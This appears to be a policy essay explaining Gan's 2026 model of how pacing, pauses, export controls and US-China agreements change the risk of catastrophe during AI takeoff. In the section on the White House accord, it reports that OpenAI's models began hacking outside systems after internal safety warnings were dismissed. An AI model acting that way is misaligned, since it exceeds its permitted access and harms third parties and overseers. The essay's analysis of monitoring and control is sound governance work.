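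|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's standard case | 16% | 20% | 65% | 68% |
| Safety research is a quarter as productive | 60% | 54% | Over 99% | 87% |
| It becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff period | 12% | 20% | 10% | 56% |
| Half of what the lab learns stops working on the strongest models | 28% | 33% | 77% | 75% |
| Danger continues after the takeoff period | 11% | 20% | 23% | 45% |

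If stronger models make safety research three times as productive, which is roughly what the AI Futures Project expects, the ceiling goes from one of the worst measures to the best. Fixed shares and the safety pause reduce risk under every assumption in the table, which is a reason to favor them if nobody knows which assumption is right.

A racing follower weakens the case for late delay even if the group is right about productivity. Under the ceiling, the follower's monthly hazards add up to roughly 2.5 before the leader finishes. That alone would mean a catastrophe in about nine cases out of ten, however safe the leader's systems were. Late delay could work only if the follower also became much safer or were much further behind.

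The group accepts poor protection against theft and distillation as a reason to slow down earlier. It is also confident that strong pacing should begin around when AI automates coding, which is month 0 in Gan's model. So the disagreement is mostly about how to spread the delay over the takeoff period.

### Whether the United States could pace alone

The AI Futures Project thinks the United States should limit the pace of its companies' AI development even if China refuses to, since the American lead gives it some room to slow down. China might also choose to slow down for its own safety. If it did not, American regulators would at least have gained experience useful for a later agreement.

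Perhaps the group's most interesting reason is security. American companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined foreign government, so if they race to superhuman AI, China might steal it almost at once. If they developed capabilities slowly and improved their security quickly, their lead could be longer at the capability levels that matter most. Gan's model doesn't include the sudden theft of a finished AI system, so it leaves out this possible benefit of slowing down.

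His safety pause does support the claim about breathing room. The leader loses its entire lead, resumes, and still finishes first, and total risk is 29 percent instead of 80. But this result depends on the twelve-month catch-up time. If the follower needed only the eight or nine months that the gap in computing power suggests, a twelve-month pause would put the leader behind for a while.

The 40 percent figure is less solid. The group calls it highly uncertain and gives the numbers only as an example. It divides the risk among three companies, which works out to roughly 1 percent a month for each. At that rate, the total risk over 18 months is about 42 percent. If pacing stretches the takeoff period to 30 months, the total at the same rate rises to about 60 percent. To keep it at 40 percent, each company would have to stay near 0.6 percent a month.

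The example also does not separately account for the risk of a catastrophe caused by a Chinese developer. Staying ahead of China does not remove that risk. In Gan's simulation of the ceiling, the follower causes almost half of the catastrophes even though the leader stays ahead throughout.

### If the first arrival does not end the danger

The main comparison depends on what happens when the leader finishes. Gan's standard assumption, which he calls first-arrival closure, is that whoever first builds AI that surpasses top experts in every field also ends the danger from the other side, for example through a defensive intervention. He does not model how this would happen. The winner would have to stop a foreign government's AI programme or make it safe, probably within months and without starting a war.

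Under the alternative, independent closure, the follower continues until it has completed its own takeoff period. Gan then gets a probability of catastrophe of 99 percent for the race, 94 percent for the leader's safety pause, and 86 percent for the 5 percent limit on capability research. Even if the leader has made its own systems fairly safe, the follower still has to pass through the most dangerous levels, and it knows much less about safety when it does.

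Which measure is best also depends on the assumption. If the leader uses only 0.85 percent of its computing power for capability research, the risk is 67 percent under either assumption, because the follower catches up just as the leader finishes. That is a poor result if the first arrival ends the danger, but the best in Gan's comparison if it doesn't. A very slow leader gives the follower little to copy, so the follower reaches the dangerous levels later and has more time to learn about safety.

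Someone who is unsure which assumption is right can weigh the two. Let q be the chance that the first arrival ends the danger. The safety pause then leaves a risk of:

29q + 94(1 − q)

This is below 67 percent if q is above about 42 percent. So someone who thinks the winner could probably secure the world should prefer the pause, which keeps the leader in a position to win, while someone who doubts this should prefer the longest delay, even though it leaves the leader no margin. In this model, the choice between protecting the lead and delaying the date depends on q, and nobody knows its value.

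The follower's own safety work can matter more than anything the leader does to its speed. These are Gan's results under independent closure, where the limit on capability research is 7.7 percent, which delays the leader by a year:

| What the leader does | Follower learns half as fast as the leader | Follower learns as fast as a full-speed leader | Follower learns half as fast but adopts half of the leader's safety progress |
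|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 99% | 94% | 94% |
| Pauses for safety research | 94% | 62% | 47% |
| Limits capability research to 7.7% and gives safety 25% | 90% | 51% | 35% |

In Gan's model, sharing safety research does little good in a race, because the leader has discovered little worth sharing, but it halves the risk after a pause. A leader that plans to slow down alone therefore has a strong reason to publish its safety research in a form that a rival can apply to its own models. The rival might not use the research, but Gan assumes that it adopts half.

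### What the calibration rests on

Almost none of the model's inputs are measurements. The model relies on the AI Futures Project's judgments and on Gan's own choices about how the danger rises with capability, how much of it comes from using an AI model rather than advancing to the next one, and how slowly the follower learns about safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes such results as a conditional scenario built from risk judgments, and also tries a starting risk of 25 percent.

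With that lower figure, the risk from the full-speed race against a follower is 28 percent. If every other hazard shrinks in proportion, the risk is about 7 percent with the safety pause, about 10 percent with the 5 percent limit on capability research, and about 50 percent with the risk ceiling. The order of the measures stays the same, so the comparison can still be useful to a reader who finds 75 percent absurdly high.

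A more serious problem is that the model fails to reproduce the estimate used to set how productive its safety research is. Gan chose that productivity so that a year's pause would lower risk to the 40 percent that the AI Futures Project had guessed for a cap on risk. When he simulates a cap on risk with the same productivity, the leader's risk falls only to 65 percent. Either the group is too optimistic about caps, or safety research late in the takeoff period is less useful in Gan's model than the group believes.

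Total risk also depends on the length of the takeoff period. Forecasts from the AI Futures Project's own model have medians of 9 to 18 months, but their slow ends range from 3.6 to 15.5 years. When Gan repeats some of his results with a 36-month period, the race carries an 87 percent risk, and the best safety pause leaves a 49 percent risk instead of 29 percent.

That pause starts in month 14.8, but progress in the model is slow at first, so the leader has covered only about 8 percent of the capability scale by then. The advice to pause while systems are fairly weak still holds, but the finding that ceilings and older-model rules backfire may not, because Gan's 36-month results with a racing follower do not include those measures.

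The follower in this model also never reacts. It does not slow down when the leader does, join an agreement, or cut corners because it suddenly has a chance of winning. The model assumes that computing power grows at the same rate whatever the rules, although in practice investors might spend less on a company that cannot use its chips for research. Gan counts any arrival without a catastrophe as a success, whichever country gets there first. A government that fears Chinese dominance would want to add a penalty for losing, which would count against the measures that leave the leader with little or no margin.

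The most useful things to measure would be how much a given amount of safety research reduces danger and how much of that benefit carries over to stronger models. Nobody can observe this directly for catastrophes, but companies could measure it for lesser failures. They could give several teams different amounts of time and computing power to make the same model safer, then apply each team's methods to the next, stronger model and count the failures that remain. OpenAI has published part of such a result, the fall in attacks on surrounding systems between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, but it has not said how much research that took or which research was responsible.

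## Ways to slow down without giving up the lead

A leading developer that slows down loses its lead because its rivals keep working. A government that wants to avoid this can slow foreign rivals too, or apply the same rule to all its own developers so that none gains on the others. It can also seek an agreement with a rival country that both will slow down.

### Slowing the followers

A follower's progress comes from its own research, which requires chips, and from diffusion. Export controls limit its access to chips. Companies can reduce diffusion by guarding their algorithms and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and by blocking customers who use a model for distillation.

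Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) proposes using such measures to secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Current estimates of the lead run from about three to eight months.

Much of the proposal is about closing loopholes. American export law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them, so Chinese companies can rent restricted chips abroad. In January the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to change this, but by May the Senate had not passed it. Anthropic also wants tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, more money for enforcement, and a law stating clearly that distillation attacks are illegal. Chip limits would also help against distillation, because training on copied answers takes computing power.

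Stricter controls might do more to preserve the American advantage in chips than to increase it. According to a study Anthropic cites, the United States will have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightens the controls. Scott Alexander's estimate for 2025 was already about ten times, though the two figures may not measure the same things.

Gan estimates how much time such measures would buy, using his model of a leader that stops for safety research while a follower six months behind keeps racing:

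| Change to the follower | Catch-up time | Probability of catastrophe with a 12-month pause | Probability if the leader pauses as long as it can without being passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 months | 29% | 29% |
| Research capacity grows half as fast | 13.3 months | 28% | 24% |
| Own research is 25% slower | 13.5 months | 28% | 24% |
| Diffusion is half as fast | 14.9 months | 25% | 18% |

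Halving diffusion adds 2.9 months, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds only 1.3. But the second change is much milder than it sounds, because the follower keeps all its chips and its research capacity still grows to 1.4 times its starting level after a year, instead of doubling. Gan leaves out what each measure would cost and whether anyone could carry it out.

Whether it works better to cut the follower's own research or to cut diffusion depends on how much the follower borrows. In the simple version of Gan's formula, cutting the follower's research by 10 percent lengthens the catch-up time by about 10 percent of the lead. Cutting diffusion by 10 percent lengthens it by about 10 percent of the difference between the catch-up time and the lead. With a six-month lead and a twelve-month catch-up time, each cut adds about 0.6 months. If the catch-up time is eight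 or nine months, as the gap in computing power suggests, chip controls are the better tool, because cutting research still adds about 0.6 months while cutting diffusion adds only about a quarter of a month.

These gains assume that the follower slows down on the day the leader stops. Slowing the follower earlier helps much more, because the lead grows in the meantime. For example, a follower might be six months behind, keep pace with the leader and borrow 80 percent of its progress. If diffusion halves while both keep working, the follower falls back until the gap is wide enough for it to borrow as much as before. With constant research speeds, the lead reaches nine months after about ten months and eventually doubles to twelve. With a nine-month lead, the leader could stop for almost 21 months without being passed, compared with about 16 if diffusion had halved only on the day of the halt.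 So better security could bring the lower end of Anthropic's target within reach, but probably not quickly.

### What a wider lead is for

A longer lead makes the world safer mainly if the leader uses it to slow down. In Gan's table, halving diffusion lowers the probability of catastrophe by 11 points. About four of those points come from the follower being slower during the same twelve-month pause, and the other seven require the leader to pause for longer. If the leader races at full speed, even removing the follower would lower the probability by only five points.

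Anthropic argues that having the lead would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules for AI, reduce the pressure on companies to release models without proper precautions, and make governments less worried that safety rules would put them behind. These benefits are plausible, but wanting the lead for these reasons doesn't commit Anthropic to slowing down. Anthropic would also profit from weaker Chinese competition, and leading companies have so far delayed releases more readily than development. A government could, for example, help a company against theft and distillation only if the company accepted limits on its speed.

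The rival may also respond badly. Gan describes what political scientists call the security dilemma, in which one country's effort to protect itself can provoke a response that leaves both worse off. China could invest more in its own chips or put more effort into stealing American models. Anthropic replies that Beijing was subsidising its chip industry years before the export controls, and that there is little evidence the controls have helped China catch up in advanced chips.

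That reply addresses the follower's access to chips better than its fear of the leader. Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028 includes an "overwhelming AI advantage" that deters aggression and gives Washington leverage over Beijing. A Chinese official could easily take that as a reason to race. But a follower far enough behind may see no point in taking risks to catch up. The danger is probably greatest while the lead is growing, because the follower can still expect to do better by acting soon than by waiting.

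### One rule for every American developer

The AI company employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 wanted international coordination. A law covering American AI companies would meet part of that demand, because each company could slow down without falling behind the other American ones.

How much a common rule would achieve depends on how long a delay the country can accept. Under the best common rule in Gan's model of three equal labs, a racing Chinese developer would overtake all three. Gan calculates that the best rule that delays the labs by at most twelve months would let each lab use 7.7 percent of its computing power for capability research. The takeoff period would then last 30 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 47 percent, excluding catastrophes that the Chinese developer might cause.

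The nearest thing the United States has to a common rule is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. Microsoft and Amazon, which also train their own models, did not sign. According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), each signatory has to put four layers of control in place:

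- **Internal controls** that monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and use, and that stop them from hacking other systems.
- **An internal team** that checks whether these controls work and fixes any problems.
- **An independent auditor or evaluator** that makes the same check from outside.
- **A committee of independent board members** that receives the reports and oversees the work.

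The accord is one page long and contains no penalties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", while Amodei called the document only "a start". The same day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The board committee might help in such a case if it hears about the warnings and is willing to overrule the executives.

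Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed and each lab still gains as much as before by arriving early. It could even speed the race up a little, since in his model labs go faster when safer systems make haste less dangerous. If every lab has to raise its share of computing power for safety research from 5 to 25 percent, racing labs raise the share for capability research from 50 to 75 percent by taking computing power away from serving customers. The probability of catastrophe still falls from 75 to 54 percent, but adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4 percent.

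The labs in Gan's model attach no value to serving customers, so real companies would probably speed up less than those labs do. The audits could also help with a later limit on speed, because evaluators who already see how a company monitors its training runs would need less extra access to check how much computing power those runs use. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but making only the four layers compulsory would still leave each company free to choose its speed.

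### Pledges that depend on others

Even without a law, a company can promise to slow down if its rivals do. The company loses little if nobody else joins, because it carries on as before. Several companies say they would slow down if others did. Inviting them to pledge this formally would remove the excuse of waiting for rivals and show which of them mean it.

A pledge to slow down only if others do has to specify who must join. If it requires every developer in the world, one refusal cancels it, but if it requires too few, a developer outside it can overtake the rest. A sensible condition would cover every developer that could catch up during the planned slowdown. The top American companies are only weeks apart, so even a one-month slowdown would need most of them, but it could leave out a company that needs a year to catch up.

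Even after every company has joined a pause, each can still gain by cheating. Suppose three equally advanced companies agree to stop and one secretly continues. Under Gan's assumptions about the value of a head start, three months of secret work raises its chance of winning the commercial prize from 33 to about 39 percent, and a year raises it to 55 percent. Inspections that catch cheating within weeks therefore remove most of the temptation, but annual audits leave much of it.

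Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper for GovAI, worked out a scheme for making pauses conditional on test results:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers receive a warning and pause related work.
4. Researchers study the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
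5. Developers resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

The third step protects the leader, whose model will usually be the first to fail the test. If the leader is six months ahead and everyone pauses for three months, the lead is still six months afterwards. If the followers could continue until their own models failed, the lead would shrink to three months, as it would under a fixed capability ceiling.

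Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to coordinate a pause. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or sign an agreement with one another. They could all hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any of their models fails its tests. Or the law could require both the tests and the pauses. Under the White House accord, each company works with its own evaluator. A shared auditor has the advantage that it can apply one standard to every company and notice when one departs from it.

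The scheme gives developers a reason not to look too hard for dangerous capabilities, since a failed test stops their work. It also gives followers a reason to dispute the leader's results, because they must stop for a danger that their models do not yet pose. Competitors who agree to hold back development may also break antitrust law, which Alaga and Schuett consider an especially important obstacle. Gan notes that American officials weigh the benefits of qualifying joint research and standard-setting against the harm to competition, and that a limit on research differs from a deal on prices. A law would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying the government.

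The Institute for Progress has proposed an if-then rule, which is agreed in advance and applies only once a stated condition is met. Companies may accept such a rule more easily before they know who will be ahead when the condition is met. As with coordinated pausing, the effect on the lead depends on whether the rule binds everyone or only the company that met the condition.

### Plan A and a pause by both countries

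None of these arrangements stops a Chinese developer from catching up. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* therefore has the US and Chinese governments act together, in what it calls Plan A. As Gan summarises it, the two countries agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They let AI advance to about the level of top human experts, pause in 2035 and resume in 2040. During the pause, both declare their computing power, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Developers may train models only in audited clusters and must make their research transparent.

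A joint pause is better mainly because it can last longer. In Gan's model, a twelve-month pause by both countries leaves a 27 percent probability of catastrophe, hardly better than the 29 percent when only the leader pauses. But the leader cannot pause alone for more than a year without being passed. Together the two countries can pause for 24 months, which lowers the risk to 7 percent, or 36 months, which lowers it to 2.3 percent.

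Those figures again assume that whoever finishes first also ends the danger from the other side. If the first finisher does not, a 24-month joint pause still leaves a 79 percent risk, because the follower knows much less about safety. A pause therefore needs to include shared safety work as well as a halt to training.

### The agreement clock

A joint pause gets harder to maintain the longer it lasts. Both countries stop advancing, so the gap between them stays the same, but their computing power keeps growing. If the follower starts cheating two years into the pause, it has far more computing power than it had at the start, so it catches up sooner and the leader has less time to notice and respond. Gan calls this the agreement clock.

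To find out when the time runs out, he assigns a value to each outcome for each country. In his example, a pause that both sides respect is worth 2.5 to each country, and an open race is worth 1. Cheating is worth 3.2 to a country that gets away with it. If the other country finds out in time, it resumes development, and the cheater gets only the 1 that an open race is worth.

Let p be the chance of detection in time. Cheating is then worth:

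3.2 − 2.2p

This is no better than the 2.5 from keeping the agreement if p is at least 32 percent. The chance of detection depends on how intensively the two sides monitor each other, m, and on how many months there are to respond, w:

p = 1 − e^(−mw)

So m × w has to be at least 0.383. When w shrinks, m has to rise.

Monitoring costs each country 27 × m in the example, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from pausing instead of racing. This limits m to 0.056, or about one expected detection every 18 months of cheating. The response time therefore has to be at least 6.9 months. Gan uses the follower's catch-up time as the response time:

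| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring | Value of racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 | 1 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.49 | 1 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 | 1 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 | 1 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 | 1 |

The agreement holds through month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would cost more than the agreement is worth. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement holds through month 31.8. The follower cannot catch up in the roughly four months that remain, so the pause can last the planned 36 months.

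Deterrence here means only that cheating brings no net gain on average. A country that cheats anyway still succeeds about two times in three. A government that wanted a 90 percent chance of catching a cheater in time would need six times as much monitoring, which neither country in the example would pay for even on the first day.

### What moves the date

The date is sensitive to nearly everything Gan varies:

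| Change to the example | Agreement holds through |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |
| Resuming development takes two months | Month 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every 3 months instead of 6 | Month 10.9 |
| The follower verifiably matches the leader's safety research | Month 25.5 |
| The follower borrows 61% of its progress instead of 81% | Month 8.0 |
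| The follower borrows 41% | Month 2.5 |
| The leader would win 60% of control in a race instead of 50% | Month 2.9 |

A tenfold gap in computing power would suggest that the follower's own research runs at about 32 percent of the leader's speed, which would put the date somewhere between months 2.5 and 8. An agreement with China as described in Gan's example would last a year and a half. An agreement with a more self-reliant China would last only a few months, unless monitoring were cheaper.

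Widening the lead before a negotiation can help or hurt the chances of a stable agreement. With fewer chips and less diffusion of technology, the follower catches up more slowly, which gives both sides more time to respond to cheating. But if the wider lead also makes the leader more likely to win an open race, and the agreement gives it a correspondingly larger share of control, the follower gains less by cooperating and is more tempted to cheat. Anthropic says the prospects for talks with China are best when the United States has a large lead. In Gan's example, that is true only if Washington offers terms that leave Beijing enough to gain from cooperating.

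Some of the values in Gan's example also don't fit well with the rest of his model. The example assumes a 40 percent risk of catastrophe if both countries race and 10 percent if both pause, but his simulations give 80 percent for the race and 2.3 percent for a 36-month joint pause. With the simulated figures, a race would be so dangerous at first that the leader would rather let the follower cheat than resume development, and no amount of monitoring can deter a follower who knows this. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and the threat to resume becomes believable after 6.1 months. The agreement holds only from then until month 10.4. With a starting risk of 25 percent instead of 75, it fails almost immediately, because the countries have less to gain from it.

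The 18.9 months is therefore not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. The mechanism behind it is more robust, because in every case Gan tries where countries start with some time to respond, they have less after two years. His example also freezes development when AI has just automated coding, much earlier than Plan A does, so its dates don't apply directly to that plan. Countries' time to respond would still shrink during a five-year pause, and would do so for longer.

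Governments could slow the fall in catch-up time by limiting the number of chips as well as how developers use them. In the model, catch-up time stops falling if computing power stops growing. Limiting chips would be expensive, since the same chips serve customers, but easier to check than a ban on certain kinds of research. The two sides could also tighten inspections as the pause goes on, or end it early on an agreed date.

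Of the gaps in Gan's account, secrecy would probably matter most to negotiators. He counts only the resources that monitoring uses. Inspectors who can tell whether a data centre is training a forbidden model may also learn how the other side builds its models or what its military uses them for. According to research Gan cites, arms control is rare because the transparency needed to prove compliance can weaken a country's security. An inspection method would therefore be very valuable if it revealed how many chips are training a model but not what they are training.

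### Where talks between the United States and China stand

The two governments have agreed on much less than Plan A requires, and neither has accepted a limit on how fast its developers may go. The alert system that Trump and Xi agreed on in September could still help with a later agreement, because it gives officials a way to ask about a suspicious event before they assume the worst. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expected as of 10 November could also help the two governments agree on which models are dangerous enough to restrict. But a country that wanted to cheat on a pause could take part in both without revealing anything about its training runs. To detect cheating, each government would have to let the other count its chips and check what they are used for.
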